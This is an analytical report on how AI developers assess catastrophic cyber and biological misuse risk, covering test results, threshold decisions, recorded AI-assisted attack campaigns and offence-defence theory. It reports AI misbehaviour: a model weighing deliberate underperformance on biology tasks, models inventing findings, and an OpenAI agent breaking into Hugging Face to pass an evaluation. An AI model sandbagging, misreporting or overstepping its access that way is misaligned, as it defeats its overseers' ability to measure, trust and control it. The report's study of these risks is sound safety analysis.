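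A simple calculation shows how much leaving out defenders could matter. Suppose an attempt succeeds 30% of the time, each attempt is independent, and the attacker can keep trying. The chance of at least one success is 83% after five attempts and approaches certainty with more. If defenders notice half of the failed attempts and permanently shut the attacker out, the chance of ever succeeding falls to 46%. If they notice 90% of failures, it falls to 32%, barely more than the chance for a single attempt. The model's score on the range is 30% in all three cases. Real defenders might also interrupt an attempt partway through, which would lower the 30%.

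But tests of models alone can also make an attack look harder than it is. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* argues that evaluations focus too much on whether a model can complete an attack by itself, and so hide progress on steps that used to need a specialist. A model that completes 31 of the 32 steps in a cyber range fails the test, but it would be very useful to a hacker who could do the remaining step. Irregular sells evaluations, so it has an interest in saying that the usual ones miss something, but its point is sound. Testers can partly address it by publishing how far each attempt got.

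### What the biology tests measure

Anthropic's threshold for known weapons, CB-1, concerns people with basic technical backgrounds. To assess models against it, Anthropic uses the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of troubleshooting questions that Zhang, Knight and colleagues also gave to novices. It considers a score notable if it is at least 22.1%, the experts' average. Mythos 5 scored 56%, Mythos Preview 57%, and Opus 4.8, the weaker public model, 47%.

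All three scores are more than double the experts' average, so the test no longer helps much in deciding which models to worry about. A high score shows that a model can give advice a novice would lack, but not that the novice could use it. In the earlier trial, novices using models often scored lower than the models did alone.

Experts working alone miss most of these questions on average, so a model could help them too, especially outside their own field. The test doesn't measure how much that help would matter to a team whose members can ask a colleague.

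Anthropic also uses two longer tasks, developed with outside specialists, in which a model plans the many stages of acquiring a virus. Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on one and 0.91 on the other, against a benchmark of 0.80. Two earlier models scored slightly higher than 0.77 on the first task. Anthropic attributes the drop to shorter answers, which left out small steps that earn marks, and it doesn't think the difference matters for CB-1. Whether it matters depends on the attacker, because an expert can fill in the small steps but a novice may not know they exist. However, a novice who could get the model to answer at all could presumably ask for more detail.

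In a third test, the model designs DNA fragments that might get past DNA synthesis companies' screening. Mythos 5 produced workable designs for 2 of 10 pathogens on at least one screening method. Anthropic's criterion for even "low concern" requires workable designs for all ten. This seems too lenient, since a real attacker wouldn't need ten pathogens, though Anthropic doubts that differences in these scores would carry over to the real world.

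Anthropic relies on tests of biological design for its CB-2 threshold, which covers novel weapons. It built the tests with Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company. In one test, the model receives RNA sequences with measured scores and has to predict the scores of others and design better sequences. Dyno had already given this task to 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology. On average, Mythos 5 beat three-quarters of them at design and more than nine in ten at prediction. In one of its eight attempts, it designed a better sequence than any of them had.

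The best of eight designs is the right score to use if the attacker has a laboratory that can make and measure all eight. An attacker without one can't tell which design is best, so the average is more relevant. Anthropic also ran a version of the test in which models got more time, twice as many tokens, and reports of eight earlier attempts with their scores. Mythos 5 improved on most measures. This version is closer to how a well-equipped team works, because such a team would learn from each round of experiments.

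*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* suggests that the RNA test may give the model too few resources. The human participants had two to three hours, while the model had one million tokens, which cost about $50. The review estimates that the people received two to ten times more resources, and it recommends publishing how the score changes as the budget grows. This is reasonable, because the larger budget changed the Lyptus result so much and because a well-resourced team, the kind of attacker in the CB-2 threshold, is unlikely to stop at $50.

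Giving a model more resources doesn't always raise its score. In Dyno's other test, models predict which modified shells of a harmless virus used in gene therapy will assemble correctly. When Anthropic supplied training data from a different type of the same virus, several earlier models did worse than they had without it. Mythos 5 scored about the same either way, which Anthropic interprets as a sign of better scientific judgement. A tester who ran only the version with extra data would have underestimated those earlier models.

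### What specialists find

Specialists can examine things that a fixed marking scheme misses, such as whether a plan still makes sense after twenty steps. For Mythos 5, Anthropic used its own experts and a panel from the consultancy Deloitte. It generally gave them an early version with its refusal training removed, along with web search and research tools. The experts praised the model's command of the literature and its ability to combine fields. Two biologists rated it at least as good as a knowledgeable specialist.

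They also found serious weaknesses. The model tended to prefer elaborate designs to simple ones that were more likely to work. It presented optimistic plans and then withdrew them when questioned, and it sometimes spotted a flaw in a request but carried on anyway. It occasionally made errors, some of which would have ruined the work if nobody had caught them.

An expert would catch many of these errors, but a novice might act on them. Anthropic's chemists reported that the model was more helpful to people who already knew more. Specialists' ratings are therefore best read as evidence of how much a model helps other specialists. Their own knowledge may keep them from noticing where a beginner would get stuck.

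To represent a team, Anthropic formed five groups of three, each with a PhD biologist, someone with operational experience and a heavy AI user. They worked on plans for a catastrophic biological scenario. Most reported moderate to high uplift across the stages, but every plan had critical gaps. There were no comparison groups without the model, so the reported uplift is partly the participants' own impression.

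In a harmless plant biology exercise, six biologists, each paired with an AI expert, had 16 hours to design a way to protect rice from an imaginary engineered fungus. Three teams included a specialist in plant disease, and two of those specialists were world leaders in their subject. Two of the three teams without a specialist beat all three teams with one on both scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

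Anthropic calls this its strongest single sign of CB-2 ability, because the model seemed to cancel out the specialists' advantage. But all six teams had the model, so the exercise compares generalists with specialists and does not measure uplift directly. With only three teams on each side, differences in personalities or in the AI experts could also explain the result. The result is still worrying, because a team that can use a model instead of a specialist no longer has to persuade a specialist to join.

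A model might also do badly on purpose. Anthropic noticed that, on a small fraction of the biology tasks, the version without refusal training considered refusing or underperforming. The company judged the effect too small to change its conclusions.

### From results to release decisions

A developer has to connect results like these to the actor or task specified in its threshold. The rest of this section examines the five decisions in the table.

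| Model and date | Actor or task in the threshold | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | A novice making a known biological threat | OpenAI treated it as High, as a precaution |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | State programmes with moderate resources | Anthropic could not confidently rule out such help, and released it |
| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | A well-resourced team making a novel weapon without a world-leading specialist | Below the threshold, but near it |
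| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | The same team | Below the threshold |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | A task: attacking well-protected systems without step-by-step direction | Critical |

**Precaution at the novice level.** OpenAI did not claim to have shown that ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could browse the web and carry out tasks, would enable a novice to make a biological weapon. But it had been preparing for a model that might. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company set out plans in June 2025 for stronger safeguards, more testing and outside experts as its models approached the High biology threshold. Anthropic had made a similar decision in May 2025. According to a summary of its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic released the model under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), its stricter set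 of protections, because it could not rule out that the model gave the uplift described in its policy.

In both cases the threshold described a novice, and the developer acted because it couldn't show that the novice would fail. The mixed results of the later laboratory trial show how hard it would have been to wait for proof, and they don't make these decisions wrong.

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a family of downloadable models. Zhang reports that the largest scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on troubleshooting and practical knowledge in biology, and that rival downloadable models did about as well. The risk added by the release therefore depends on whether the baseline includes those rivals.

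OpenAI applied the same precautionary reasoning to cyber. Irregular notes that in February 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High without waiting for definitive evidence that the model could automate an attack from start to finish. The High threshold describes a task, so the missing evidence concerned the model's ability, not the user's skill.

Claude Opus 4.6 came out in the same month, and Anthropic warned that clearly showing a model to be below its next threshold might soon be "difficult or impossible under the current regime" (quoted by Zhang). The assumed actor was now a state programme rather than a science graduate. A state programme already has trained staff, so a tester would have to show that the model adds nothing important to what they can do. Tests designed around the gaps in beginners' knowledge and skills can't show that.

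The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thought Anthropic was right to release the model under ASL-3, but argued that its process was breaking down and was not on track to reliably give the right answer for later models. Anthropic changed the process that month. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of its Mythos Preview assessment, the revised policy puts less weight on whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on the overall level of risk. With this change, Anthropic is more candid about what the tests can support, but outsiders have less to check, because a developer can defend a judgement of "low risk" in more ways than it can defend a score.

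**Mythos 5 and the revised threat actor.** Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 abilities largely by default, since it had not ruled them out for earlier models. The difficult question was whether Mythos 5 had CB-2 ability. A model has CB-2 ability if it can replace the rare human experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to novel weapons. A well-resourced team using such a model could complete a project that would otherwise need one of a few world-leading specialists.

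Anthropic placed Mythos 5 near the threshold but below it. The model was weak at open-ended ideas, judged strategy poorly and recovered badly from serious errors, so the company believed it could not replace most kinds of world-class expertise. But the company concluded that the model could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams and "materially increase their chances of success".

Those two conclusions are compatible only because of how the threshold now describes the actor. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the wording used to focus on helping expert-backed teams and now requires the model to substitute for a specialist. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but a model that materially improves an expert team's chances would arguably have met a test based on helping such teams. Anthropic made the change on 26 May, two weeks before it released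 Mythos 5. Readers therefore can't compare "below CB-2" in June with the same phrase in April, though the timing doesn't prove that the company changed the threshold to fit the model.

One of Anthropic's reasons for discounting the impressive test results also applies poorly to a well-resourced team. The reason was that getting the best out of a model takes scientific skill, skill with AI and repeated attempts. A novice lacks all of these, but a well-resourced team could hire people who have them, and Anthropic's own exercises gave every team an AI expert. The other main reason for caution, that nobody had made the designs in a laboratory to test whether they worked, applies to any attacker.

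Anthropic considered more than the classification when deciding how to release Fable 5. It added new filters on advanced biology and planned to give vetted researchers access to the unfiltered abilities. The filters are meant for people who use the model through Anthropic's own service. The company acknowledges that a highly capable state making a determined attempt would have a significant chance of getting the unfiltered abilities anyway, for example by stealing the weights, though it doesn't believe such states are prioritizing this. It rated the overall risk of catastrophe from novel weapons as low but higher than for any previous model.

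Anthropic reached the same conclusion about its next models, Opus 5 in July and Mythos 5.1 in September, though it held the judgement on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, justifies the decision mainly by comparing the model with Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below CB-2. Opus 5.5 also received the same expanded biology safeguards as Fable 5.

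Comparing models saves time, but if Anthropic was wrong about Mythos 5.1, it is probably also wrong about Opus 5.5. The outside review of the Mythos 5.1 decision agreed that the model was probably below CB-2, but noted that the evidence may have come from fewer than ten experts, only three of whom rated its help with chemical weapons. It also criticised Anthropic for disclosing no independent check of its chemical and biological findings. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names two outside evaluators that tested that model before release, METR and Frontier Design. Frontier Design had run the rice exercise, which suggests that it looked at biology again, though the announcement doesn't confirm this.

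In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz points out an inconsistency in the decision on Opus 5. The model did marginally better than Mythos 5 on virology but had weaker biology filters than Fable 5, and he asks why Fable 5 needed the stronger ones. Anthropic's answer was that Opus 5 wasted effort checking itself and over-complicated its designs. These are failings in long projects, so they are more reassuring about novel weapons than about a novice who needs a few good answers.

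**Astra and a threshold that specifies no actor.** On 7 August 2026, after a few days of tests, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold in cyber. It restricted the model's access to networks and tools and paused internal work that didn't meet the new rules. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the threshold.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because its training data might have included those flaws, OpenAI built a new set from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while using far fewer tokens. In the process, it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested it against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it built working attacks on both from previously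 unknown flaws.

This evidence fits the threshold more closely than anything in the biology decisions, because the model did what the policy describes. However, the threshold refers to "many" hardened critical systems, and OpenAI's published examples are a browser and an operating system. Both are very widely used, but neither resembles the control system of a power station. OpenAI may have more evidence that it has not published. It also released benchmark results for a version with the access it plans to give vetted defenders, so those results don't show what an ordinary customer could do.

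Assumptions about the attacker matter again when OpenAI decides who may use the model. At first, only a small group of testers would have access to its most advanced cyber abilities. For everyone else, the company relies partly on refusals. In its tests of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent, someone who made ten would have about a 59% chance of getting at least one past the refusals. OpenAI also uses other filters and account monitoring, so the true chance of success should be lower, but it still depends on how persistent the attacker is.

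OpenAI has since given a Critical rating to a second model, GPT-6 Cyber, which it released to a small group of vetted customers on 5 November, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

### Whether a test can show that a model is safe

David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the Canadian institute Mila, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe" (quoted in Zhang). He doesn't expect any amount of investment to solve this in the foreseeable future.

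A model that fails every attempt at a task in testing may still be able to do it. If it fails ten times out of ten, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A hundred failures out of a hundred would lower that limit to 3%, but at that rate a thousand attackers trying once each would still succeed about 30 times. These limits apply only to the tools and budget that the tester chose. GPT-5.3 Codex solved many tasks with ten million tokens that it had failed with two million. Anthropic expects that better prompts and software could probably fix some of the faults its experts found in Mythos 5, such as invented citations.

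The other half of Krueger's claim is less secure. A success shows that a model can do something under test conditions, which isn't enough to show that it is dangerous. Mythos 5 more than doubled the experts' score in virology, but this doesn't establish that a novice could work in a laboratory. Mythos Preview completed a network attack, but nobody was trying to stop it. Failures can also be informative if capable testers with generous budgets keep finding the same weakness in different kinds of test. Anthropic makes roughly this argument about Mythos 5's poor strategic judgement. Such evidence lowers the probability of disaster without excluding it, and most safety decisions in other fields rest on similar evidence.

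Developers have responded by treating a model as though it has crossed a threshold when they can't rule that out, which has allowed them to put protections in place early. But they have applied this rule unevenly. Anthropic would need compelling evidence to treat a new model as below CB-1, the threshold for known weapons, yet it accepted an uncertain judgement that Mythos 5 was below CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, where the possible harm is greater. The extra filters make this less troubling, but a well-resourced state is the actor most likely to get past them and could also do the most with the model.

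Precaution also has drawbacks. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by August Anthropic had cut the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85%, because the filters were stopping so much legitimate work, though it still blocked fields such as virology and toxicology. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026), Anthropic sends most cybersecurity tasks given to Opus 5.5 to an older model, so unverified defenders get the weaker tool too. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its most capable models adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the monitored work.

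These costs give a developer a reason to decide that a model is below a threshold when the evidence is unclear. They also make it worth learning more after release. Anthropic could relax Fable 5's filters two months after launch because it still controlled the model, and it could have tightened them just as quickly. A developer that lets people download a model can't do either, so its assumptions about the attacker's budget, skill and patience have to be right before release.

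## Recorded attacks and who carried them out

Developers can check their assumptions about attackers against the people they and others have caught. Most of the public evidence comes from threat-intelligence reports, in which a company or government agency describes attacks it has investigated, including who seems to have been responsible, what they wanted and which tools they used. Cloud and security companies have published such reports for years, and AI developers now publish them about people who misuse their models.

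### What a developer can see

An AI developer can read what an attacker asked its model to do, which the victim almost never can. But the developer can't see what the attacker does with other companies' models, and it may mistake the attacker for a customer. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a political hacker who worked for a month entirely through access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so the activity seemed to come from those customers.

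The developer also chooses which cases to publish. Anthropic says that its September cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found, so they don't show how skilled the typical attacker is. Anthropic has analysed a broader set of 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds of them had used AI to write malware, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Anthropic thinks the most dangerous users stood out less for technical skill than for how well they combined models and tools into an automated operation. Even this broader set leaves out attackers Anthropic didn't detect, and careful attackers are harder to detect.

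The companies also have products to sell and benefit if readers think the threat is serious, though that doesn't make their findings false. Anthropic used a 2025 report on an espionage campaign to urge security teams to adopt AI for defence, and Amazon's cloud business, AWS, ended a report on hacked firewalls by recommending its own security products.

A report is more convincing when another company has independently observed the same campaign. In the September report, Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group that reached some of its targets through hotel WiFi, and notes that Microsoft had described the same method two months earlier. Few published cases have this kind of support.

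### A state-linked group and the 80–90% claim

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described a campaign in which attackers used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins and attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. A spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry said that China does not support hacking, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*.

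Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work on its own. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, such as the move from scouting a network to attacking it and the choice of which data to take. In two examples in the report, Claude worked for one to six hours while a person spent two to twenty minutes reviewing and approving its work. On those figures, the person accounted for roughly 1% to 14% of the time.

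It is hard to know what the 80–90% figure measures, because Anthropic did not publish a calculation. It based the figure on the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity. If the figure mostly reflects the number of actions, it is less remarkable than it sounds, because ordinary scanning software has long sent thousands of requests automatically. The human share would have been much larger if Anthropic had counted important decisions instead.

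Several outsiders did not believe the claim. According to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, the security researcher Daniel Card called the report a marketing stunt, and Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the digital traces that let other organisations check whether the same attackers have been in their networks. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a worried American senator that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning that companies were using fear to shape regulation in their own favour, according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*.

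Academics interviewed for Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* were more measured. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, thought the operation looked like a hybrid, with AI doing the work under human direction, and found the 90% figure hard to accept. One of her reasons was that, according to Anthropic's own report, Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the attackers had to check its results. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University thought the account was plausible in many respects but probably overstated, and still saw reason for concern.

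The complaint about missing indicators was fair, and Anthropic has since published indicators for several of the campaigns in its September 2026 report. But these can't settle the argument over how autonomously the AI acted. A trace in a victim's network may show that someone broke in, but it seldom shows whether a person or a model gave the command, so an outside auditor would need Anthropic's own logs to check.

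The doubts about AI agents' ability have held up less well. In late 2025 some researchers argued that agents could not yet carry out multi-step tasks without human input. By the following spring, Claude Mythos Preview had completed AISI's simulated network attack by itself. It was a stronger model than the one used in the earlier campaign and it faced no defenders, so the result doesn't prove Anthropic's figure for that campaign, but it makes the general claim about AI autonomy easier to believe.

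The exact percentage matters less for the adversary model than what the group gained from AI. Its members used mostly common open-source tools and already knew how to run an espionage campaign. AI let them attack many organisations at once with little human effort, which is close to what Murray and colleagues call volume uplift. A tester who asked only whether a model could do things that state hackers couldn't would have missed this gain. OpenAI's High cyber threshold is better suited to detecting it because it concerns bottlenecks to scaling attacks. Nobody knows how many of the 30 organisations the group would have broken into without AI.

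The Russian group in Anthropic's September report gained scale in a similar way. It targeted more than 20 organisations, concentrated in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and used AI at every stage, including to rebuild its tools whenever security software detected them. These spies evidently thought AI was worth using. That casts some doubt on one result in the study by Murray and colleagues, whose simulated experts expected AI to hinder the most capable spies more than it helped them.

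### An amateur and 600 firewalls

AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking individual or small group, apparently motivated by money, that gained access to more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. These devices control traffic into and out of a network. There were fewer victims than devices because some organisations owned several.

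AWS could see this attacker's work unusually well because the attacker had left plans, source code and victims' data on a publicly accessible server. The files covered work with at least two companies' AI models, so AWS, unlike Anthropic, was not limited to a single model. They also included the attacker's notes on failures, which few reports have.

According to AWS, the attacker had low to medium skill. The campaign worked because the firewalls' owners had left login pages open to the internet with weak passwords and no multi-factor authentication, and it did not exploit any flaw in the firewalls themselves. In several organisations the attacker also copied complete databases of login details and tried to reach backups, which attackers often do before deploying ransomware. But the attacker mostly failed at anything beyond the simplest methods, could not adapt when conditions differed from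 the AI's plan, and moved on when a target was well protected.

This fits a finding from RAND's trial that novices gained most from AI on the first questions in each chain of tasks. AI seems to have similarly helped the firewall attacker get started but not complete the harder work. That limitation mattered less than it would in an exam, because the attacker could choose another victim. An evaluation that scores a model only on whether it can complete a difficult attack would give little warning of a campaign like this one.

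The campaign would also fit poorly with OpenAI's High threshold, because firewalls with weak passwords are not "reasonably hardened targets". OpenAI could reasonably answer that its framework is for severe harm and that nobody has reported any from this campaign. Still, an attacker who wanted to cause harm rather than make money could have looked for a hospital with a weak password.

AWS judges that an operation of this size would once have needed a much larger and more skilled team. But AWS had no comparison group, and criminals were scanning the internet for weak passwords long before chatbots existed. The breadth of the campaign is therefore weaker evidence of uplift than the custom software, which AWS thinks the attacker could not have written alone. An earlier case in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) also suggests uplift, as a criminal with only basic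 coding skills was selling ransomware made with AI.

### Attackers who are neither experts nor amateurs

Other recorded attackers are harder to place at either end of this range. Anthropic's September report describes an espionage operation in China's Hunan province in which two of the operators were undergraduates studying computing and communications. The group targeted about fifty organisations. Its automated research found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product, which the group confirmed in its own laboratory. Separately, it collected more than a dozen possible zero-day vulnerabilities in a month, though these may not all be real, since Claude often invented findings in the 2025 campaign. One of the operators was not a typical student, having interned at a security company and being in the process of applying for a job in offensive hacking.

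The political hacker who used stolen keys was a single French speaker who broke into at least 14 of 42 organisations in the spring of 2026, several of them through a previously undocumented flaw. The firewall attacker could not do anything like this a few months earlier. Anthropic presents the case as an example of AI closing the gap between activists and professional spies, but it doesn't say how skilled the hacker already was, so readers can't tell how much the model helped.

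The table sets these cases beside the cyber attackers in developers' policies.

| Attacker in the policy | Closest recorded case | How they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft: a low-skilled actor | The firewall campaign | Little difference in skill, but the successful attacks were on weakly protected systems |
| Magic: a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing | The Hunan group | Several people, one with industry experience; budget unknown |
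| OpenAI's Tier 2: a small organisation | Criminals whom Anthropic links to ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion | A loose set of affiliates, each with its own tools |
| Google DeepMind: well-resourced state actors | The 2025 espionage campaign | Google DeepMind may have had theft of its models in mind |

Anthropic concludes that the main difference between state hackers and everyone else is now intent, not sophistication. Its cases support a narrower claim, that some individuals and small groups can run campaigns that used to need a team. The cases can't show how many of the people who try this succeed, because Anthropic chose the most notable ones. But they may understate what the same people could do with better models, since none of the attacks involved the company's most capable models, Fable and Mythos.

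### An intrusion with no human attacker

The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 involved no malicious user. OpenAI said its models acted only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem" (Fortune, 2026). A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account of the incident agreed that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July, but had not known at first that it was responsible. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. For a time, neither company could have recorded the attack correctly. Other public records that name a human attacker, or none, may be wrong for the same reason.

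OpenAI published a technical report in late August. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, the agent behaviour behind the break-in had appeared in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier, and the company concluded that alignment had failed as much as security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed, or failed to act on, several warning signs.

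METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, wrote a separate analysis at OpenAI's request. OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Readers therefore depend mainly on OpenAI's own account of the earlier weeks, when the warning signs appeared.

Most of the adversary model does not apply to a case like this. The models had the skill, OpenAI supplied the computing and the time, and the aim was to pass a test. Uplift has no clear meaning either, because there was no person whose performance could be compared with and without AI. In the risk formula that multiplies attackers by attempts, something like the number of capable agents a developer runs would have to replace the number of attackers. The chance that each agent attacks would depend on its training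 and on how closely the developer monitors it.

Protections designed around malicious users, such as OpenAI vetting its customers, banning accounts and training a model to refuse criminal requests, would not have helped much here because nobody had made a criminal request. Thresholds that describe a task work better in such cases, which supports OpenAI's decision to leave the attacker out of its main cyber thresholds.

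### The record in biology

The public record on AI and biological weapons is very thin. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that it knew of no private company that had yet published evidence of possible misuse of its platform to develop such weapons. It then described five cases of its own. None was an attack, and Anthropic does not claim that anyone involved intended harm.

All five concern working scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its service. At least four had links to state-backed research. Their work on viruses or toxins could lead to medicines or vaccines but could also help someone make a weapon.

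The help they got varied. In a project on bird flu, Anthropic's filters blocked the work on its better models, and the company judged that the weaker ones had given mainly clerical help. In another case, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a complete grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. That could save an expert a lot of time, but the experiments would still need a laboratory and trained staff.

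These are specialists with institutions behind them, not the novices assumed in the lower biological thresholds of OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic says that two projects on toxins went ahead largely unimpeded because it had designed its filter to keep known weapons from novices.

Novices may be seeking help with weapons without appearing in Anthropic's cases, which come from a search for people who hid who they were and what their work was for. Someone with little training who asks openly for such help will probably be refused, and Anthropic hasn't published how often that happens.

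There is also more than one possible reason why they hid. Anyone in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve has to disguise their location to use Claude, whatever they use it for. When Anthropic checked 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversary states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic uses the five cases to argue that only vetted users should have access to Claude's most advanced biological abilities, and doesn't treat them as evidence of an imminent threat. One researcher's instruction to keep the identities of toxins vague in progress reports is more suspicious than a disguised location, but it could also have an innocent explanation, such as commercial secrecy.

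The clearest recorded attempt to build a physical weapon with AI involves conventional arms. According to the same report, a group in northern Yemen used Claude in place of software engineers while developing guided missiles. Anthropic blocked many of its requests, but not all. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. It already had hardware and some expertise, so the model supplied one missing capability, which wasn't enough on this occasion.

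### What an absence of attacks can prove

Anthropic and OpenAI first said in mid-2025 that they could not rule out their models giving novices meaningful help with biological attacks. That gives less than two years of evidence, which is a short period for testing the argument, sometimes made, that an attack would have happened by now if AI made them much easier.

Two years without an AI-assisted biological attack are only weak evidence that the risk is low. They would be 98% likely if the true chance of an attack were 1% a year, and still 64% likely if it were an alarming 20%. Someone who began by thinking the 1% and 20% rates equally plausible should now favour the lower one by only about 60 to 40. At the usual 95% confidence level, two years without an attack rule out only a yearly chance above about 78%, which hardly anyone has proposed.

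The record may also be incomplete. A person who tries to make a weapon and fails may leave no public trace, and some deliberate releases would be hard to distinguish from natural outbreaks. Attacks take time to prepare, so someone who started preparing with a 2025 model might not have attacked yet.

If AI had made such biological attacks easy enough to expect three a year, the chance of seeing none in two years would be about one in 400. The record is therefore evidence against a sudden wave of attacks, but it is very weak evidence about whether a rare disaster has become several times more likely.

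Cyber attacks have the same problem at the extreme end, although many attacks have been recorded. One criminal group in Anthropic's September report demanded between $1.5 million and $2.5 million from a victim. The higher sum is 1/400 of the $1 billion in California's definition of catastrophe. Analysts can use the many extortion cases to estimate how often extortion succeeds, but an attack on a power grid would need different access and probably a different motive, so they can't estimate its likelihood from the number of stolen databases.

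## Theory and expert judgement on whether AI favours cyber attack or defence

Recorded attacks can't show whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, because prevented break-ins are rarely recorded publicly. Researchers discuss this question as the offence–defence balance, meaning whether a change in technology makes attack or defence relatively easier at a given cost.

### Ways to measure the balance

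Analysts can measure what each side has to spend (relative cost), the share of attacks that succeed (success rate) or the total losses from attacks (total damage). These measures can move in opposite directions. In the invented example below, AI makes attacks cheaper and also helps defenders notice them sooner, while defenders' spending stays the same.

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of an attempt | $10,000 | $100 |
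| Attempts per year | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Success rate | 2% | 0.5% |
| Successful attacks per year | 20 | 100 |
| Attacker's cost per success | $500,000 | $20,000 |
| Average loss per success | $1 million | $150,000 |
| Total damage per year | $20 million | $15 million |

Relative cost has moved in the attackers' favour, because each successful attack now costs them a twenty-fifth of what it did. The success rate has moved in the defenders' favour. Total damage has fallen by a quarter, although five times as many attacks succeed. People who agree on all these figures could still disagree about whether AI favours attack, depending on which measure they use.

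Of these measures, total damage is closest to what a catastrophic misuse evaluation is about. But like the yearly totals of Murray and colleagues, it can fall while the risk of a single catastrophe rises.

### Why the balance depends on the organisations

Rebecca Slayton argues in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017) that sweeping claims about cyberspace favouring one side are misguided. She defines the balance for a particular pair of adversaries, by subtracting the cost of an operation from its value for the attacker and for the defender, then comparing the two results. The costs depend mainly on how well each organisation manages complicated technology, so two companies with identical software can face very different balances. They also depend on the attacker's goal, because stealing a file is much easier than making a machine fail in a precise way.

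Slayton's main case is Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. She concludes that it very likely cost the attackers much more than it cost the defenders. By relative cost alone, defence had the advantage, yet the attackers still did damage. She also estimates that each side saw the benefits as roughly a hundred times the costs, so cost probably had little influence on either side's decisions.

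The firewall campaign that AWS investigated fits her argument, because the same attacker with the same AI tools succeeded against weak passwords and gave up on well-protected targets.

A developer can't make a separate release decision for each pair of adversaries, so it still needs an overall judgement. That judgement depends on how many organisations have weak defences and what attackers want from them, and the developer can't learn either by testing the model.

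A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, predicts that if both sides have comparable tools for finding flaws, the advantage will shift to areas where people still add something, such as niche skills, insiders and operations against physical equipment. A state trying to repeat Stuxnet would need all of these, while an extortionist looking for any victim might need none. AI could therefore help ordinary criminals a great deal and make much less difference to the attacks most likely to cause a catastrophe.

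### How more effort can help attackers first and defenders later

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe examine how the balance between attack and defence changes when both sides invest more. In their simple model of attacks on software flaws, growing investment favours attackers when investment is low and defenders when it is high. AI may have a similar effect to growing investment, since it lets both sides do more with the same resources.

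In a simplified version, a program has ten flaws, both sides search for them separately, and defenders fix every flaw they find. Attackers need to find at least one flaw that the defenders have missed.

| Chance that each side finds any given flaw | Chance that attackers have a usable flaw |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
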